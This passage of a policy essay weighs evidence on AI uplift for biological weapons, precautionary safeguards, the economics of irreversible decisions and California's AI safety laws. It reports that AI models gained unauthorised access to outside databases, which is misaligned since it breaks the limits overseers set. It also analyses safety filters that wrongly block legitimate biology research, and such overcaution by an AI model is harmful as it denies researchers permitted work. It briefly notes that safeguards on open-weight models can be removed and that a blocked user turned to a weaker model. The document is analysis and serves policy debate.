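They therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a later analysis. Their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. This suggests that AI helped people start and keep going, though few finished.

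### High scores and small effects

A model can outscore virologists on a test and still give little help to a beginner at a laboratory bench. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

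The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks, looking at a decision that participants could make entirely on a computer before any work by hand. Only 29 participants had used a combination of materials and a method that could work, and 12 of them (41 per cent) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. The higher count put the completion rate at 21 per cent, which made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle.

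The true success rate for the manual step may be lower than that, since people who chose badly might also have been worse at lab work. Still, part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was due to wrong advice, which better models can remove.

Small errors matter more over a long task than in a test. Suppose a project involves 20 decisions and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would get a user through all 20 only 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). A model that is right 98 per cent of the time would do so 67 per cent of the time. An eight-point gain on a test could therefore turn a model that rarely gets users to the end into one that usually does, to the extent that advice alone can get them there.

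For the same reason, trial results go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when newer models were already in use. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift, though they have not shown it with new participants. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a whole design task. Amodei nevertheless thinks biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks that became obvious in 2026.

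### Signs that someone wants to try

According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons in October 2026. This is evidence of motive, but interest falls far short of an attempt, and intelligence services can rarely publish the basis for such remarks.

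In September, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). In one, a group tied to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work on making a virus more harmful. Anthropic's systems blocked the request (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*), and the group turned to another company's model with weaker safeguards.

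Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder interviewed, warned that it would be a leap to treat these cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. The diseases are current threats to public health, and armies have ordinary reasons to study infections that could affect their troops. Some of the scientists hid their identities, but they may have done so only to use a tool that Anthropic does not offer in their countries.

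Even if the worst suspicions about these people are correct, they were trained scientists with institutional support. Their cases are poor evidence about Amodei's "disturbed loner", who has no such training or support and whose motives we mostly have to infer.

### Acting because nobody could rule it out

The companies adopted safeguards without waiting for the laboratory trial. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required them for any model that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined that Opus 4 could do this. But the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on relevant tests, and some outside testers found it unlike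 anything they had tried before. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it "could not rule out the need" for them.

An ordinary trigger imposes stricter safeguards when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's policy also applied the stricter level when the company had not yet shown that a model was far enough below the threshold. Uncertainty could therefore trigger stricter safeguards, and the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted lighter ones.

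Anthropic's main new safeguard was a narrow set of biological-weapons classifiers. It also paid outsiders to find ways around them, and tightened its security to make Opus 4 harder to steal. It said it might remove the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI took a similar step in July, when it classed its new ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it admitted it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary. Fortune (2025) quoted one of its researchers as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the accompanying safeguards. Some of the evidence came from a very small test. The agent correctly answered four of ten hard biology questions, compared with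 1.5 for the earlier o3, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. Ten questions cannot establish that a model is dangerous, but such a jump is a fair reason to doubt that it is safe. OpenAI also classed the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" as a precaution.

*Risky Business*, published by NTI, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. The laboratory trial now allows a rough check on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's precautions, because participants used Anthropic's Opus 4 from the start and OpenAI's GPT-5 from August, without classifiers. They got little further than people who had only the internet. The simplest reading is that neither company's safeguards were yet necessary to stop novices.

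But Anthropic would have had to wait nine months for that result, and it still doesn't rule out a substantial effect. Its decision looks reasonable because the safeguard was narrow and easy to remove. The weakness of "cannot rule out" as a test is that danger becomes harder to rule out as models improve, so every new model will eventually fail. At that point the company is no longer responding to evidence about a particular model, and it should defend the safeguard as a permanent rule, including its drawbacks.

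### What the filters cost biologists

Those burdens fall mainly on disease researchers, because a vaccine researcher's question may look exactly like an attacker's. Anthropic said its classifiers would inevitably block legitimate work sometimes. It expected this to affect only a narrow range of requests, but did not say how many in its announcement.

Even a good filter could block many legitimate questions. Suppose people send an AI model a million biology questions a month, 100 of them from someone who means harm. A filter that stops 95 of those and wrongly stops 0.5 per cent of the rest would block about 5,000 legitimate questions, more than 50 for each dangerous one. The harm this does depends on what the blocked users lose. If each block means a biologist spends ten minutes with a textbook, the total is about 830 hours a month. The loss could be far greater if a block stops a small laboratory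 from using the best available tool on an outbreak.

To reduce this drawback, Anthropic lets some organisations apply for exemptions. It checks that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules, and it keeps monitoring them. This is sensible for a large university or drug company, but it covers only organisations that already have a relationship with Anthropic. A student, an independent researcher or a clinic in a poor country is therefore more likely to remain subject to the filter.

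Ortutay reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to its latest models against biological research that could also be used to make weapons. Koblentz's point about the five cases applies here too, since much of that research is normal medicine. Companies can measure how much legitimate research they block more easily than they can measure the danger. They can have biologists review a random sample of blocked requests and publish the share that were legitimate. Without that figure, nobody outside a company can tell whether its filter is proportionate.

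### Skill, materials and motive

Sceptics say that information was never the main obstacle to a biological weapon. A chatbot does not directly supply the other things an attacker needs: materials, a place to work, the will to go through with it, and tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down.

The laboratory trial supports the sceptics on skill, and so does a test of judgement by the company Gamow Labs. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step. But one-sentence hints showed that they often had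 the necessary knowledge, so their failure may be easier to fix than a gap in understanding.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that sceptics lump together very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a full procedure in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has described before. They believe the simplest route to harm requires only the basic skills, which American universities teach to many people. Those universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

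Most of those graduates had teachers, though, and a lone attacker would not. The trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence about people working alone. Only 9 of the 153 novices finished the core tasks in eight weeks, so the work is hard for beginners. But five of the nine did it without AI, which shows that a few determined beginners can succeed with the internet alone. This makes the danger look greater, but it also makes AI seem responsible for less of it.

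The sceptics have a strong point about materials, which the trial could not test because Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and ingredients. Participants never had to buy anything suspicious or build a laboratory. But the difficulty of getting materials protects people only as far as suppliers check who is ordering what. The sceptics' point is therefore an argument for screening orders, which both Amodei and the critics Kapoor and Narayanan support.

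Motive is harder to judge. Sceptics doubt that many people want to cause an epidemic, whereas Amodei expects more attempts if attacks become easy. The remark by the head of MI5 gives Amodei's view some support, but nobody knows how many people would try.

### The trial that would settle most

The dispute over skill is the easiest of the three to resolve. Researchers could repeat the 2025 trial with current models, again using a stand-in for anything dangerous, and compare four groups of novices: one with only the internet, one with AI without filters, one with the public version of the AI, and one with a human expert who answers questions by video.

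The expert's group tests whether the trial can detect useful help. If people with a personal tutor did no better than people with a search engine, the trial could not detect it, and a poor result for AI would be weak evidence that AI doesn't help. If the tutored group did much better, researchers could see how much of the gap between those two groups AI closes. Comparing the two AI groups would show how much protection the filters give and, if the researchers recorded every wrongly blocked question, how much ordinary work the filters disrupt.

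The trial would also have to be large or long enough to detect a difference between the groups. If 6.6 per cent of the internet group finished, as in 2025, each group would need roughly 320 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. More people would finish if they had more time. If 20 per cent of the internet group finished, about 80 people per group would be enough, so a longer trial might cost less than a larger one.

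Sceptics and supporters of early rules should write down beforehand which results would change their minds. If novices with unfiltered AI did nearly as well as those with a tutor, the skill argument would be much weaker and Casado would have his evidence of marginal risk. If they did no better than the internet group while the tutored group succeeded, there would be much less reason to fear that these models could give a loner a virologist's skills. Neither result would hold for long, so researchers would have to repeat the trial as models improved. The tutored and internet groups' results should change slowly, so researchers could reuse them for a year or two and recruit new people only for the AI groups, at some loss of rigour.

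## Which mistake is harder to undo

A new laboratory trial would take months, and in the meantime governments would have to restrict the models or leave them alone. Either choice could be a mistake, so it matters which one they could correct later. Supporters of early rules point out that nobody can undo an epidemic or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Critics reply that governments seldom repeal a rule once they have an agency to enforce it.

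The technology policy scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Amodei cites this "Collingridge dilemma" to explain why Anthropic first focused on measures that kept governments' options open, such as disclosure laws and export controls on chips.

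Whether to act early or wait depends on what people would learn by waiting and what they could still undo afterwards.

### A decision over two periods

Suppose that using a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and that it has a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous. A government can allow it now, or wait one period while researchers find out for certain whether it is safe, and allow it only if it is.

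If the danger is a single, irreversible loss of 300, allowing the technology now is worth 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 300 = −10. Waiting gives up the first benefit and brings the second only if the technology is safe, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Now suppose the government can stop all use after a first loss of 30. Allowing the technology is then worth 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 7 in the first period and 9 in the second, or 16 in total. Waiting is still worth 9, so the government should allow the technology now.

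Both results assume that researchers can discover the danger without anyone using the technology. If the danger can be discovered only through use, the government learns nothing by waiting. With the irreversible loss, it would face the same gamble a period later with less to gain, and would do best never to allow the technology. With the smaller loss, waiting would only postpone the benefits.

| Possible loss | Allow now | Wait, and learn by waiting | Wait, and learn nothing |
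|---|---|---|---|
| 300, irreversible | −10 | 9 | 0 (never allow it) |
| 30, after which use stops | 16 | 9 | 7 |

A small trial may reveal the danger before the full loss occurs. If the government first allows 5 per cent of normal use, and both the benefit and the irreversible loss shrink in proportion, the trial has an expected loss of 1 (0.5 − 0.1 × 15). If it reveals the danger reliably, the whole plan has an expected value of 8. But if even a small trial can cause the full loss of 300, that value falls to −20.5. Fraud is closer to the first case, because a few users can cheat only a limited number of people, while a contagious pathogen is closer to the second.

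### When time brings the answer

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the case for waiting in 1974, using the example of a proposal to develop wild land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains that the case assumes the development is irreversible and that information about its consequences arrives over time, whether or not anyone builds. A planner who overlooks this will undervalue waiting. The correction, called the "quasi-option value", is the value of waiting when the planner will learn something minus its value when she will not. In the irreversible version of the example, it is 9 − 0 = 9.

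This value can reverse a decision. If the chance of danger is 5 per cent, allowing the technology now is worth 5, and a government that expects to learn nothing should allow it. A government that will learn the truth within a period should wait, because waiting is worth 9.5. At 2 per cent, even that government should allow it now, because allowing it is worth 14 and waiting is worth 9.8. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong.

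*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, some industries will be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's abilities. People learn about the risk only as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

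The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology first in the least dangerous industries and speed up later. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate it with a 20 per cent initial chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster would lower the chance of one from 20 to about 8 per cent. Full adoption would take about 40 years if the new technology grew 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grew 1.8 points faster. In the model, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster, because faster progress increases the possible damage and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

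Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their results. Their economic model describes how fast industries adopt AI, which is a poor guide to misuse because a criminal can use an AI system that a government has approved only for schools. They also acknowledge that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Their argument that companies will adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage applies more widely.

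### When only use brings the answer

The economist Joshua Gans objects to what he calls "lab learning", the assumption that time alone will reveal the dangers. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that the chance of discovering a harm in a given period rises with use, from zero with no use to 100% with full use.

The ability to stop using AI after discovering a harm is a reason to adopt it sooner. In the version of the example with a loss of 30, a government that could never learn should allow use only if the chance of danger is below one in three, because above that the expected loss exceeds the benefit of 10. A government that learns from the first period should accept any chance below one in two, because it risks the loss only once and keeps the benefit for both periods if the technology is safe.

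If adoption is irreversible, the effect of expecting to learn more depends on what the government believes at the start. An optimistic government should adopt AI more slowly than it otherwise would, in case it gets bad news. A pessimistic one may have reason to allow a little use that it would otherwise have forbidden. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* likewise recommends small experiments over a pause.

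Fisher and Hanemann had already suggested two questions for such cases: whether only development can reveal the answer, and how much development it takes. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. AI misuse includes both kinds of case. Nobody can predict every trick that fraudsters will invent, so some evidence has to come from real use. For biological weapons, researchers can test novices in a supervised laboratory, as Hong and colleagues did, which is much safer than finding out through a public release. Gans assumes that full use quickly reveals any harm, but a rare attack might not happen for years after a model had made it possible.

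Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but its interests differ from society's. They prove that the policy with the best worst-case guarantee is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. Choosing what to limit would be the hard part in practice, because computing power and the number of users both measure scale, but a single user could start an epidemic.

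Other economists favour a regulatory sandbox, meaning a supervised trial before general release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator either release a system immediately or send it to a sandbox, then release or withdraw it after the trial. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a strict limit on experiments. A sandbox works best for a product with a known purpose, such as a program that assesses loans, but a trial of a frontier model with honest volunteers would show little about what criminals would do with it.

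Signal detection theory, which engineers use to decide when an alarm should go off, also shows why it matters whether a government can lift a rule. In the example with the loss of 300, a permanent ban loses 20 if the technology is safe, while allowing a dangerous technology loses a net 280. Weighted by probability, these losses are 18 and 28, so the government should impose the ban. It should decide against the ban after a reassuring test only if that result is at least 1.6 times as likely for a safe technology as for a dangerous one (28/18). A ban that lasts one period loses only 10 if the technology is safe, which raises the required ratio to 3.1 (28/9). A government therefore needs less evidence of danger to justify a ban that it will really lift.

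### The ratchet

Clark doubts that governments lift such rules. In his 2024 essay looking back on GPT-2, he wrote that "policy is a ratchet and things tend to accrete over time". He argued that people who worry about catastrophe tend to propose giving some regulator a great deal of power, and that the power governments receive today becomes the minimum they will have in future, even if the fear later proves exaggerated. He cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors in the United States, as a warning.

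This matters more the longer a technology would have been useful. Suppose the technology that risks an irreversible loss of 300 would bring benefits for 20 periods instead of two. Allowing it now is worth 170 (200 − 30). Waiting one period, and then allowing it if it is safe, is worth 171 (0.9 × 190). The two are almost equal, but society gets nothing if the government never lifts its restriction, so waiting makes sense only if the government is almost certain to keep its promise. If the loss were 3,000, however, allowing the technology now would be worth −100, and even a permanent ban would be better. The ratchet is therefore a strong objection to rules against moderate harms, but a much weaker one to rules against the very worst harms.

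Clark went so far as to guarantee that nobody would be able to take the power back. History does not support a claim that strong:

| Rule | Introduced | Loosened or ended |
|---|---|---|
| British requirement that someone walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles | 1865 | 1896, for light vehicles |
| US guidelines on experiments with recombinant DNA | 1976 | From 1978, as evidence of safety grew |
| US warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener | 1977 | 2000 |
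| US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" | 1994 | 2004, when it expired |
| US pause in funding some research that makes viruses more dangerous | 2014 | 2017 |

The US government also relaxed its limits on exporting encryption software in 2000. But these cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often rules are repealed, and some of the rules lasted for decades. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a power will end. In 2001 Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

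The rules that ended soonest had either an expiry date or an agency that could revise its own guidelines. Wealthy software companies campaigned against the limits on encryption. A rule that delays a medicine has weaker opponents, because the patients the medicine would have saved do not know who they are. A ban can also stop people from collecting the evidence that would justify lifting it, especially when people can only learn whether a technology is safe by using it.

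### Reactors and crops

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, and between 1978 and 2012 it did not authorise the construction of any new power reactors. By the late 1980s, building a reactor in the United States cost several times as much as it had around 1970, after adjusting for inflation. Critics blame safety rules that changed while reactors were under construction and forced builders to redo finished work.

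Researchers still disagree about how much of the increase was due to regulation. Utilities began canceling orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. American builders also used many different designs, while France repeated a few standard ones and its costs rose much less. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which the commission approved in 2012 under a simplified procedure, still cost more than twice the original estimate. Regulation probably explains part of the rise, but removing it would not have made reactors cheap.

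The delay also led to deaths, because coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mainly through air pollution. No reform can help those who died because a coal plant ran in place of a reactor. Congress eased regulation slightly in 2024, almost half a century after the commission opened, by passing the ADVANCE Act, which instructed the commission to work more efficiently and cut some of its fees.

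Europe's caution about genetically modified crops has also lasted a long time. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel later found that it had unduly delayed approvals. Farmers elsewhere planted modified crops widely. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign that foods from these crops were less safe to eat than other foods, but European farmers continued to grow only one modified crop, a type of maize. In December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to ease the rules for some gene-edited plants.

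Europeans had plenty of other food, so the delay probably did them little harm. It may have done more harm in poorer countries. Scientists engineered golden rice around 2000 to prevent a vitamin deficiency that can blind and kill children. The Philippines approved it for planting in 2021, but a court there revoked the approval in 2024. Regulation was not the only obstacle, since the first versions contained too little of the nutrient to do much good.

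Europe could learn from fields in America without taking the risk itself. Countries that restrict AI can similarly watch those that do not, but watching would not protect them from a pathogen made elsewhere.

### The search for false alarms

Critics often cite nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which they chose because they look like cases of overreaction. A fairer test would count all the alleged overreactions and check how many were real. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) attempted this in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts on regulation, and found 88 alleged false alarms.

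Hansen and Tickner returned to the subject in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a 2013 volume from the European Environment Agency, an EU body. The agency wanted to fill a gap in its 2001 volume, which mostly covered early warnings that governments had ignored. According to Irish Environment, only four of the 88 alleged false alarms were in fact false alarms: swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation, and Southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease. In about 30 cases the evidence showed a real risk. The others were still unclear, or the dispute was about how the risk was defined. The review concluded that fear of false alarms was "misplaced".

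That conclusion goes further than the count allows. Four out of 88 is less than 5 per cent, but among the cases with a clear answer the figure is four out of about 34, or 12 per cent. The list contains only cases that somebody had complained about, so neither figure is an error rate for precaution in general. That could make the result more impressive, since critics had reason to name their best examples. But it is hard to prove that a restricted product was harmless, so some of the unclear cases may be false alarms. A rule that addresses a real risk can also have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. And nobody can list the products that companies never developed because they expected a ban.

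In the same volume, *More or less precaution?*, by the publisher, the European Environment Agency, names "vested interests" as one source of opposition to the principle. The publisher's view is a reason to check the reviewers' classification carefully, but it does not show that they got it wrong.

The four confirmed cases also show that how easily a mistake can be undone depends on the remedy. The mistaken warning about saccharin led to warning labels, a mild measure that Congress could easily remove. In 1976 the US government responded to a mistaken warning of a swine flu epidemic by vaccinating more than 40 million people. Some of them developed a serious nerve disorder that doctors linked to the vaccine, and that harm could not easily be undone.

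### A duty to mark AI text

A recent dispute in Europe concerns a rule in the EU's AI Act that critics already consider a false alarm. The rule requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that others can identify it. Anthropic complies by making its Claude models slightly more likely to choose certain words. Readers can't notice the difference, but software with the right key can detect the pattern in a long enough text.

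In August 2026, Mike Masnick argued on Techdirt, the technology blog he founded, that the law is "aimed at a threat that never really materialized". He wrote that legislators feared deepfakes, but most people have recognised fake content as fake. People who dislike all use of AI can treat the mark as proof of cheating, even if a writer used AI only to correct a draft.

The 2024 elections support Masnick, but his claim about deepfakes is too broad, since fake sexual images have hurt many people. That harm comes from pictures, so it is little reason to mark text. Criminals do use AI to write phishing emails, but they can avoid the mark by using an open-weight model that doesn't add one or by rewriting the message. The better objection is therefore that a mark on text will mostly identify people who are not trying to deceive anyone.

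Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays. AI wrote 100 of them, and students used it only to improve the grammar in another 400, which the university allows. If the detector finds the mark in 90 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, it flags 210 essays, and 120 of them (57 per cent) are by students who followed the rules.

The law is only partly to blame for this. Masnick acknowledges that the EU's code of practice does not require a mark on text that a model has only corrected or translated. Anthropic marks such text anyway, though he concedes that separating it from text the model wrote would be complicated. Anthropic also introduced the mark worldwide, saying it had no "durable" way to confine it to the EU. Masnick doubts this, since websites routinely block users by country.

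Anthropic could switch off the mark with a software update, so this is one of the easier precautions to reverse technically. If a university wrongly expelled a student, the damage to that student would be harder to undo. A rule against universities treating the mark alone as proof of cheating would reduce that harm without waiting for Europe to change the law.

### Releases that nobody can recall

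Some releases are harder to reverse. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy and, as the 1918 influenza experiment showed, cheaply remove its safeguards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama model, which leaked online a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request.

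| Release | Can the developer withdraw the model? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, for approved users | Yes | What a few known people have learned or made |
| Hosted, for the public | Yes | What many users have learned or made |
| Open-weight | No | Every copy, including altered ones |
| Leaked or stolen | No | Every copy, held by people the developer may not know |

Even a hosted model can cause irreversible harm. If someone uses it to make a contagious virus, shutting the model down the next day will not stop the epidemic. But Arrow and Fisher's argument applies directly to the choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights, because a developer that hosts the model first can still publish the weights later but cannot undo publication.

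Suppose an open-weight release is worth 12 a period and a hosted one 10, because people can adapt an open model to their own needs. If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous open model would cause an irreversible loss of 300, publishing it now is worth 24 − 0.1 × 300 = −6 over two periods. If the company instead hosts it for the first period, can stop after a loss of 30, and publishes it only if it proves safe, the plan is worth (10 − 0.1 × 30) + 0.9 × 12 = 17.8. This assumes that hosting reveals the danger. A hosted model's filters may conceal what people could do without them, so the company should also have testers try to misuse the model with the filters removed.

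Openness has real benefits, and Bernardi and colleagues list innovation, outside scrutiny and a wider distribution of power. Withholding a model also gains only limited time, as the GPT-2 episode showed. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt as well, by making misuse harder, blocking attacks and limiting the damage from those that succeed. An open model remains available permanently, but it becomes less dangerous if defences improve faster than people can improve the model.

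### Making an early rule easy to drop

Legislators can make a precaution easier to reverse by giving it an expiry date, so that it ends if they later do nothing. Suppose legislators have a 10 per cent chance of returning to a subject in any given year. A useless rule without an expiry date would then last about ten years on average, while one that expires after three years would end on time unless somebody made the case for renewing it. But a useful rule can also lapse because legislators are busy or divided.

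A review keeps a useful rule in force, but it achieves little if nobody has decided what evidence would end the rule, or if the rule prevents anyone from gathering that evidence. A restriction on biological research with AI should therefore exempt approved scientists, so that they can continue their work and report how the restriction hinders them. The reviewers should not belong to the agency that enforces the rule, since its staff may have an interest in keeping the rule.

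Narrow rules are easier to drop because fewer people organise their businesses around them. Amodei now wants the US government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, but only when the risk involves cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, or automated research that could make these risks worse. He also wants protection against political favouritism. This power would be much narrower than a general licensing requirement for AI development, though reversing a release would come too late for an open-weight model.

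The form of a rule also affects how easily it can be undone. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. A company can remove a software filter in a day, but if a rule leads it to close a laboratory and dismiss the staff, repealing the rule will not bring the team back. Companies that have paid for a licence may also defend the licensing system because it keeps out new competitors.

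The default when legislators fail to act should depend on which mistake would be worse. A duty to mark AI-generated text should lapse unless someone shows that it helps, because the harm it prevents is modest and society can respond later. A ban on publishing the weights of a model that has failed a test for biological weapons should stay in force until a review finds good evidence that publication is safe. The developer could still offer the model through its own service with safeguards, and could publish the weights if the ban ended.

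## How laws and company commitments have handled the uncertainty

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier AI developers to guard against catastrophes, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires developers to disclose how they manage the risk. In November 2026 his administration recommended reviving some of the provisions he had vetoed. Other governments and some AI companies have moved in the same direction at different speeds.

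### The bill that required prevention

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. According to Lawfare, the bill's main provisions also included compulsory outside audits and liability for catastrophic harm.

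This proposal would have turned the argument for early rules into law, with milder requirements than a licence. The developer would have judged whether the remaining risk was reasonable, without an official approving the model in advance. The state could have sued for penalties if a violation led to harm or an imminent threat.

Pho (2026) recalls in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress opposed the bill, objecting that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. They were right about the evidence, since no AI model had caused a critical harm in 2024 and the few controlled studies of biological uplift had found little. But the bill was meant to stop such harms before anyone could observe them. The objection is stronger against the audits and shutdown duties, which depended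 only on a model's size and cost, than against the ban on release, which depended on what the developer found.

Newsom accepted that the state should act before a catastrophe, but he thought the bill was wrong to single out the most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would hold even the most basic uses of a large model to strict standards.

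His first point has some force. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2024 could be matched in 2026 by one that takes a quarter as many, and the law would not cover it. But this is a reason to let officials adjust the threshold, which is a smaller change than a veto.

### Disclosure instead

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers to propose something better. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on history, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research, a broader range of evidence than the members of Congress had accepted. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

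SB 53 followed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

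A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not forbid a company from releasing a model that carries such a risk.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach" in its analysis of the bill. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, legislators left out the duty to build a full shutdown capability, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. They also dropped a plan to let the attorney general update the rules. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends rule changes to the legislature.

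SB 53 belongs with the evidence-seeking rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described it as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. The law's only substantive requirement is that a company keep its own promises, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to do so with GPT-5.3-Codex. A company can still weaken those promises if it publishes and explains the change.

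Some critics thought the legislature had given away too much. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law's safety and liability provisions. ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that no agency could set minimum standards or enforce them. The free-market side was more content. AEI, the think tank where Howell works, has published strong criticism of early AI rules, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

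New York made a similar change within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, would have barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, though it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed its own transparency law in 2026.

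### What the first year showed

The main study of SB 53's first year is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It reports that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed have become documented concerns, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It treats the law as a first step. California still has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. The state also needs more capacity to check companies' claims and must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

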